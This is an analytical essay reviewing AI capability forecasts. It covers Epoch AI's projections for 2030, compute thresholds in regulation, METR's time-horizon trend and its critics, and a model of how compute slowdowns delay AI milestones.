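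According to a May 2026 piece on the same list, classic reasoning benchmarks are dead, and anyone designing a new one has to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or human experts who still outperform AI. This supports the general expectation that AI would saturate benchmarks quickly, but not the predicted date for any particular benchmark.

### Theorems, and Erdil's objection to extrapolation

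The projection fell furthest short in mathematics. Epoch AI expected AI to help mathematicians flesh out sketches of proofs and translate them into formal, computer-checkable language. It gave proving a substantive new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement. Epoch AI had no systematic benchmark for this task to extrapolate from, but called it plausible before 2030.

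In October 2026, thirteen months after Epoch AI published its projection, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dates the proof to 18 October and the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to the following day. Epoch AI had projected that AI would help with formalising proofs in 2030. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

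Six months before *AI in 2030* appeared, Erdil (2025) warned about this kind of gap in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in the group's own newsletter. Erdil argued that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already partly do, but misleads about the rest and leads forecasters to expect slightly better versions of current systems. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over only tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Within a decade, language models could do tasks for which no one had written down such rules. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics and image generation.

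Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that roughly 20% of work, by wages, is exposed to language models and that automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. A productivity gain of about 17.6% on this share adds roughly 0.8% to output. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for an improved version of today's language models. However, it keeps the exposed share fixed for a decade, and most of the gains are likely to come from tasks that AI can't do yet.

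For those tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computing is enough if the algorithm is good. Erdil thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, and lack only the algorithm. The compute needed to find one is between what developers have used so far, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a chance of up to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher.

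The events of 2026 support Erdil's criticism more than the alternative. Spreading probability evenly over so many orders of magnitude is close to admitting ignorance, and the calculation gives no date for any particular ability. But Erdil was partly right about the order in which abilities would arrive. Evolution had far longer to refine human movement and perception than scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be among the easier things for AI to take over. Forecasters who looked at what AI could already do had tended to expect the opposite.

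*AI in 2030* can be read as projecting only a minimum, and as a minimum it has held up. That is good enough for someone deciding whether to build a power station, but much less useful to someone preparing for what AI might do, because the charts may omit the abilities that matter most. Not every missing ability will arrive on schedule, either. In a test that Epoch AI lists from July 2026, leading models played the same board game 30 times and got no better at it.

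### Obstacles to deployment

Models can do well on benchmarks long before anyone uses them for work, so Epoch AI rated four possible obstacles to their use in each of five areas of research. "Clear" below marks the ratings in which Epoch AI was more confident.

| Use | Reliability | Fitting into existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable |
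| Mathematics | Manageable | Uncertain | Clearly manageable | Manageable |
| Predicting how molecules behave | Clear obstacle | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Clear obstacle |
| Desk research in biology | Obstacle | Manageable | Clearly manageable | Manageable |
| Weather prediction | Uncertain | Clearly manageable | Manageable | Manageable |

The ratings depend heavily on how easily people can check the results. A programmer can run the code, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to learn that a predicted molecule doesn't work. Epoch AI worried that mathematicians would have to get used to formal proofs before they could trust AI's output. This looks like less of an obstacle now that AI can write the formal proofs itself.

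Cost isn't an obstacle anywhere in the table, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year. Epoch AI also checked whether there would be enough chips. About three billion people work, each for about a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks could be done remotely. One H100 for each remote worker active at any moment would require 250 million H100s, compared with a projected stock of 600 million in 2030. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, so reaching the projected stock would require it to roughly double every year for five years, which is slower than it has been growing.

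Epoch AI projects modest gains for science, with AI assistants raising productivity in desk-based research by at least 10% to 20%. It bases this estimate on trials with programmers. Six of seven studies found gains of 20% to 70%, but the other, arguably the most rigorous, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%. Gains in medicine will take longer because a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval. Most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 will therefore have been in trials already when the projection came out.

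Reliability may be a bigger problem than the table suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass such thresholds.

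The authors first project the largest training run of each year from spending, computing power per dollar and the length of runs. They assume that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will be distributed roughly as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many are close to the largest. They then sample a projected number of new models from that distribution and count those above the threshold. They include only notable, publicly known models and don't count further-trained versions of a model separately.

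| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ operations by start of 2027 | By start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even the median scenario departs from pure extrapolation. Epoch AI describes spending on the largest training run as growing about threefold a year, but going from $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 requires growth of only 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI had lowered the 2030 figure from $300 billion after calculating that the models would need too much electricity.

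In a backtest with data up to 2022, the projected number of new models in 2024 was off by 5 on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. These are decent results, but the backtest used a simpler version of the method that extended the trend in training compute directly, so it did not test the spending assumptions.

The projection had about 10 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026. A mid-2025 list from Epoch AI has 33 models above 10²⁵ but only two with estimates above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 soon became the third. Reaching 30 by January 2027 would require a sudden increase in the number of very large models developers train. There are plenty of chips for this. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 30,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had enough for nearly 60 such runs at once.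 But if developers would rather use their compute for experiments and for improving existing models, the count will be lower than projected.

Outsiders may never be able to settle the matter, because developers publish so little. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI often estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from half the 10²⁶ threshold to double it. A regulator relying on public information often could not tell whether the law applied to a model, so a compute threshold works only if developers must report the compute they use.

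If the projection is roughly right, a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which covered a handful of record-breaking models in 2025, would cover more than 200 by 2030, most of them far behind the leaders. Regulators could hire more staff or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold would exempt increasingly capable models, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2030 would achieve as much as a 2025 run using about 19 to 4,200 times as many operations.

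A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest model. If it covered every model with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, about 11 new models would exceed it in 2030 under the median scenario, few enough for a regulator to examine one by one. This threshold would also exempt models more powerful than any that existed when the EU wrote its law.

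## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Training compute is an input, and the capability that a given amount of it produces keeps changing as algorithms improve. METR's time horizon measures capability more directly, in hours of skilled human work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

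### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person can do the easiest in a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take a working day or more. A computer scores all of the tasks.

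To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks without human times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

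P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S shape as the sigmoids forecasters fit to growth over time, but it shows how one model's chance of success varies with task length.

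The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t = h · 4^(−1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a slope, β, of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, rather than chance. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems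 as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

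METR also read samples of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The newer o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it abandoned the task too early in 16. o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that horizons grew partly because models got better at recovering from mistakes, which matters more in longer tasks.

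### Forecasts for the end of 2026

By late 2025 there was some doubt about which growth rate to extend. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the end of the year, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Starting from five hours, the horizon d days later is

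h = 5 hours × 2^(d / T)

where T is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.7 | 17 hours |
| 135 days | 2.7 | 33 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 86 hours |

The 89-day doubling time comes from Time Horizon 1.1, the set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

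| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the enlarged set | 95% interval on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 1 to 2.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

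The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161), and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The models hadn't changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Extrapolating the growth rate over several years also compounds the effect of that task selection.

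The starting point is even less certain than the doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon spans a factor of more than four, while using a doubling time of 135 days instead of 210 changes the one-year forecast by a factor of only two. Part of this uncertainty cancels out if the forecast is only about what METR will measure next on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a set of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon.

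On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Growth from five hours to 12 would take almost nine months with a 210-day doubling time, and between five and six months with a 135-day doubling time.

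In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded in March that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would take about three doublings, or one every 108 days, which is between METR's rates for models since 2023 and since 2024. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on how the model did on long tasks. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

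In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of about 16 hours. That was already above Cotra's 20th percentile, with more than seven months of the year left.

### The faster trend since 2024

Data other than METR's also suggest that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: METR's horizons, a mathematics index, an index built from an unusual coding test called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

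To put many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In one common version, which Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's scale has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and unlike an hour of work, a point on it has no meaning outside the index.

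Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure using only the data up to some date, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, and repeated the test with later dates. On METR's horizons, the mathematics index and the capabilities index, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line for that data means exponential growth. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

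This is good evidence of a trend break in 2024, but weaker evidence about its cause, because developers made several changes at about the same time. They began training models to reason, expanded reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts), and let models use more computing power to answer each question. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so recent training may have helped less there. Epoch AI also had only a year of earlier WeirdML data to compare with. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

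The data also don't show whether the rate changed once or is still increasing. Several curves that accelerate continuously forecast about as well as the two lines. A forecaster can extend the newer line if the rate changed only once, but that forecast will be too low if the rate is still increasing.

There may have been another break since. Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index, and METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check METR's conclusions about the causes.

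All eight of Epoch AI's curves were straight lines or could bend upwards, and none had a ceiling. The comparison therefore can't rule out the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which has its turning point in June 2025. The horizons METR has measured since then are a better test. METR's revised estimate of 3.6 hours for GPT-5 raises the sigmoid's implied ceiling from about four and a half hours to around seven, but METR's central estimates of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 16 for Mythos Preview are still well above that.

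The interval for Opus 4.6 extends below seven hours, so that measurement alone doesn't rule out a sigmoid with a turning point in mid-2025. But a sigmoid's growth rate falls to half its initial value by the turning point and keeps falling afterward. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, METR's central estimates doubled about every three and a half months, faster than in the years before, so a turning point in mid-2025 now looks very unlikely. METR's data can't exclude a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling until growth has visibly slowed.

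### What an extra hour is worth

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used a flexible curve to model how difficulty depends on the time the task takes humans.

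The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their scoring measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as the GPT-4 generation.

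Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, and another of their findings partly supports METR. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart after rescaling. METR's line seems to be a good record of rising ability, though its values in hours are less reliable than its shape.

The units matter for a forecast of month-long tasks, though, because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty increases with length beyond that. Horizons will jump if difficulty levels off again and stall if it rises more steeply, even if models keep improving at the same rate.

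Cotra gives a reason to expect it to level off. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the last, but they routinely divide a month-long project. Many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks, and an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it works even partly, one person's working time will stop being a good measure of difficulty. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need.

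### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

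The logarithmic scale explains the difference. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor c, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and ln h is too high by ln c. This raises the whole line without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts projected dates by about five months with a doubling time of 131 days, or eight months with one of 207 days. Even a tenfold error, which Kwa and colleagues considered, would shift the dates by only one to two years.

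An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks shorter than a typical professional's. Suppose that when the time a typical professional needs rises tenfold, the time METR records rises only eightfold. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows, with a doubling time of about 187 days instead of 207.

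Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. Its task times were estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates understate how long the easier bugs would take someone new to the code, which would make early models' horizons look too short and later growth too fast.

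### Tidy tasks and hired outsiders

In a sharper critique, *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers.

METR largely admits the point about the tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already listed the differences that Witkin quotes. Automatic scoring leaves little room for judgment, no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone, and few tasks penalise a single mistake heavily or require careful use of a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. METR later found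 similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. It also found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

These replies support the growth rate in task length better than the task lengths themselves. But a computer can score even the messier half of the tasks, so the comparison could easily miss a slower trend in truly open-ended work. Kwa and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such a trend for the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

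The people METR timed are skilled, and most attended highly ranked universities, but they came to each task as outsiders. Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own codebase and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI models' results were in line with the contractors' times. If that gap held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of an insider's work. METR now tells readers to interpret a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Employers mostly want to know how AI compares with their existing staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work.

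Only 286 of the hired professionals' 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and METR leaves out the failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. This makes AI look worse than it should, because a task that half the people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

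In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and no evidence of reliability. It is a low bar for a product, but the professionals themselves succeeded only slightly more than half the time. Marcus is right that reliable performance is much further off. With the slope from the earlier example, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or less than four minutes instead of 12 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

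*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by another writer, mentions that one of the paper's authors has answered the methodological criticism and thinks the central findings still hold. That seems right for the trend on well-specified software tasks. Witkin's objection to extending the trend from those tasks to whole occupations is stronger, because the chart can't support that step without evidence from actual workplaces.

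### When a model solves nearly everything

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data, and small differences in the results change the estimate a lot. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours. The table gives the 50% horizon implied by different success rates on those tasks, for two slopes of the curve. One slope matches the fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons that was typical in 2025. The other matches the gap The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

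| Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon with a fivefold gap | Horizon with an elevenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours | 32 hours |
| 70% | 43 hours | 68 hours |
| 80% | 80 hours | 171 hours |

With about 20 long tasks, two more completed tasks raise the success rate by ten percentage points. Going from 60% to 70% would add 17 hours to the time horizon under the steeper slope and 36 hours under the flatter one.

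METR's own intervals follow this pattern. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 solved most of the new tasks as well, and its upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein insisting that the measurement was extremely noisy.

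The newest points are therefore the most dramatic evidence of acceleration, but also the least reliable. Lee concluded in April that the leap to Opus 4.6 could be real or a statistical artefact. The leap to Claude Mythos Preview was probably partly real and partly an artefact. Marcus cites a graph by Ramez Naam that shows Mythos close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure. The evidence for a break in 2024 doesn't depend on these points, because the break also appears in other measures and at horizons METR could measure well.

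Forecasters could switch to the 80% horizon, which the existing tasks can still measure, as Marcus points out. If a model's 50% horizon were five times its 80% horizon, an 80% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 80 hours, but forecasters couldn't rely on that ratio staying fixed. The two horizons grew at the same rate until 2025, but Opus 4.5 then set a record for the 50% horizon with an 80% horizon about the same as older models'.

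METR built a harder set of tests. It stopped adding models to the old chart after Mythos Preview in May, and Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new set on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, citing a report in MIT Technology Review, they added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set, along with more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential.

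To test the models' judgment, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him, and he welcomed the more creative tests. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's code because a computer can check each attempt quickly. They have much less to train on when teaching a model to choose good research directions, because it may take a long time to find out whether a choice was right.

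## How the forecast moves when compute, policy or research speed changes

METR plots its time horizons against release dates, so its trend line can't be used to predict what would happen if developers bought fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied the horizon to compute instead. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they projected that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implied.

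### A horizon built from compute and algorithms

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A · C)

Doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. The second equation, which economists use for the growth of ideas, describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. If training compute and experimental compute also grow together, at a rate g, then

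growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. Compute counts twice, because it pays for larger training runs and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over those years. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

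Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at 0.95. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives about 0.9, so horizons should grow almost as fast as compute, which matches OpenAI's data.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained by nearly the same method, so compute varies while the algorithms don't. On logarithmic scales, the relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line across four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families, but it flattened a little at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because they had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks. If the flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay the arrival of one-week tasks by seven years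 instead of two.

The most questionable assumption is that research isn't automated. The equation for algorithms has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so a million AI researchers would add nothing unless they had more chips for experiments. The model therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The team acknowledges this, and an appendix adds human researchers to the model. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

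AI agents that do research could change that result much more. If they made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, the appendix's formula would give a cut of only a quarter to a third. But agents run on chips, so a shortage of compute would also slow the workforce's growth.

### OpenAI's spending plans, then and now

The compute series covers OpenAI's research and development from 2018 to 2025 and leaves out the cost of serving users. Whitfill and colleagues built it from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how intensively they ran. For later years, they used OpenAI's own forecast up to 2030, which the journalists Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its earlier rate until roughly 2028 and then grows more slowly.

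Some arithmetic shows why the delay is so long. Suppose the trend would have reached a milestone x years after the slowdown begins, and growth falls to a fraction f of its former rate. The milestone then takes x/f years, so

delay = x · (1/f − 1)

The dates 2029 and 2033 imply that f is very roughly a quarter, so progress during the slowdown takes about four times as long. A milestone that the original trend would reach one year into the slowdown is delayed by three years, and one it would reach two years in is delayed by six. Harder milestones are therefore delayed the most, and one-month tasks at 80% success arrive seven years late.

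OpenAI's plans have grown considerably since then. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion, and in July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July figure includes infrastructure and covers 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

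Actual spending has risen quickly too. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts research and development at roughly $19 billion for 2025. 张's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026) puts it at $8.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. Both figures include costs other than compute. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected to burn $17 billion in cash during 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that this forecast has since risen to $45 billion.

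The delay depends on how fast compute grows, and that growth can slow even while budgets rise. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that, as of early 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Spending would double in 2027, then grow by an average of only about 30% a year. If each dollar also buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing every year, compute would grow 1.7- to 2-fold a year, down from roughly 3.3-fold in the past. That makes f about a half, so a milestone that the old trend places one year into the slowdown would slip by one year instead of three.

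The horizon is also already longer than the model assumed. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, about 16 hours, is noisy, but it is only 3.4 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a month in the first half of 2028. With METR's newer figure of 131 days, it would do so in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown begins. So 2033 now looks much too late for this milestone, even if the slowdown starts on schedule. The model is more useful for tasks that take people a year or longer.

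### Seven systems with both numbers

Better data on compute and horizons would improve the estimate of γ, but very little is public. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones from public evidence up to 12 August 2026 and became an audit of that evidence. Of the 62 AI systems selected, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both.

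All 35 open-weight systems in the sample, whose developers publish the trained model, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Only closed systems had horizons, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026. Developers decide what to disclose, so an analyst can't treat the missing values as random. Whitfill and colleagues worked around the missing data by using one company's total spending in place of each model's compute, and by testing γ on open models far from the frontier. Both choices are sensible, but neither shows that γ has the same value for the closed models they were forecasting.

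Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record came from a single METR programme. These results share tasks and scoring methods, so any error in the methods could affect all of them at once. Costa also found that METR's revised tasks steepened the trend. Across seven models measured on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

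Costa chose the systems for this analysis and warns that they aren't a census. Still, the audit suggests that public data can support the general claim that slower compute growth means slower progress, but can't determine the size of the effect to within a factor of two. A forecaster who uses such a model to forecast a date of 2033 should show how that date changes with γ.

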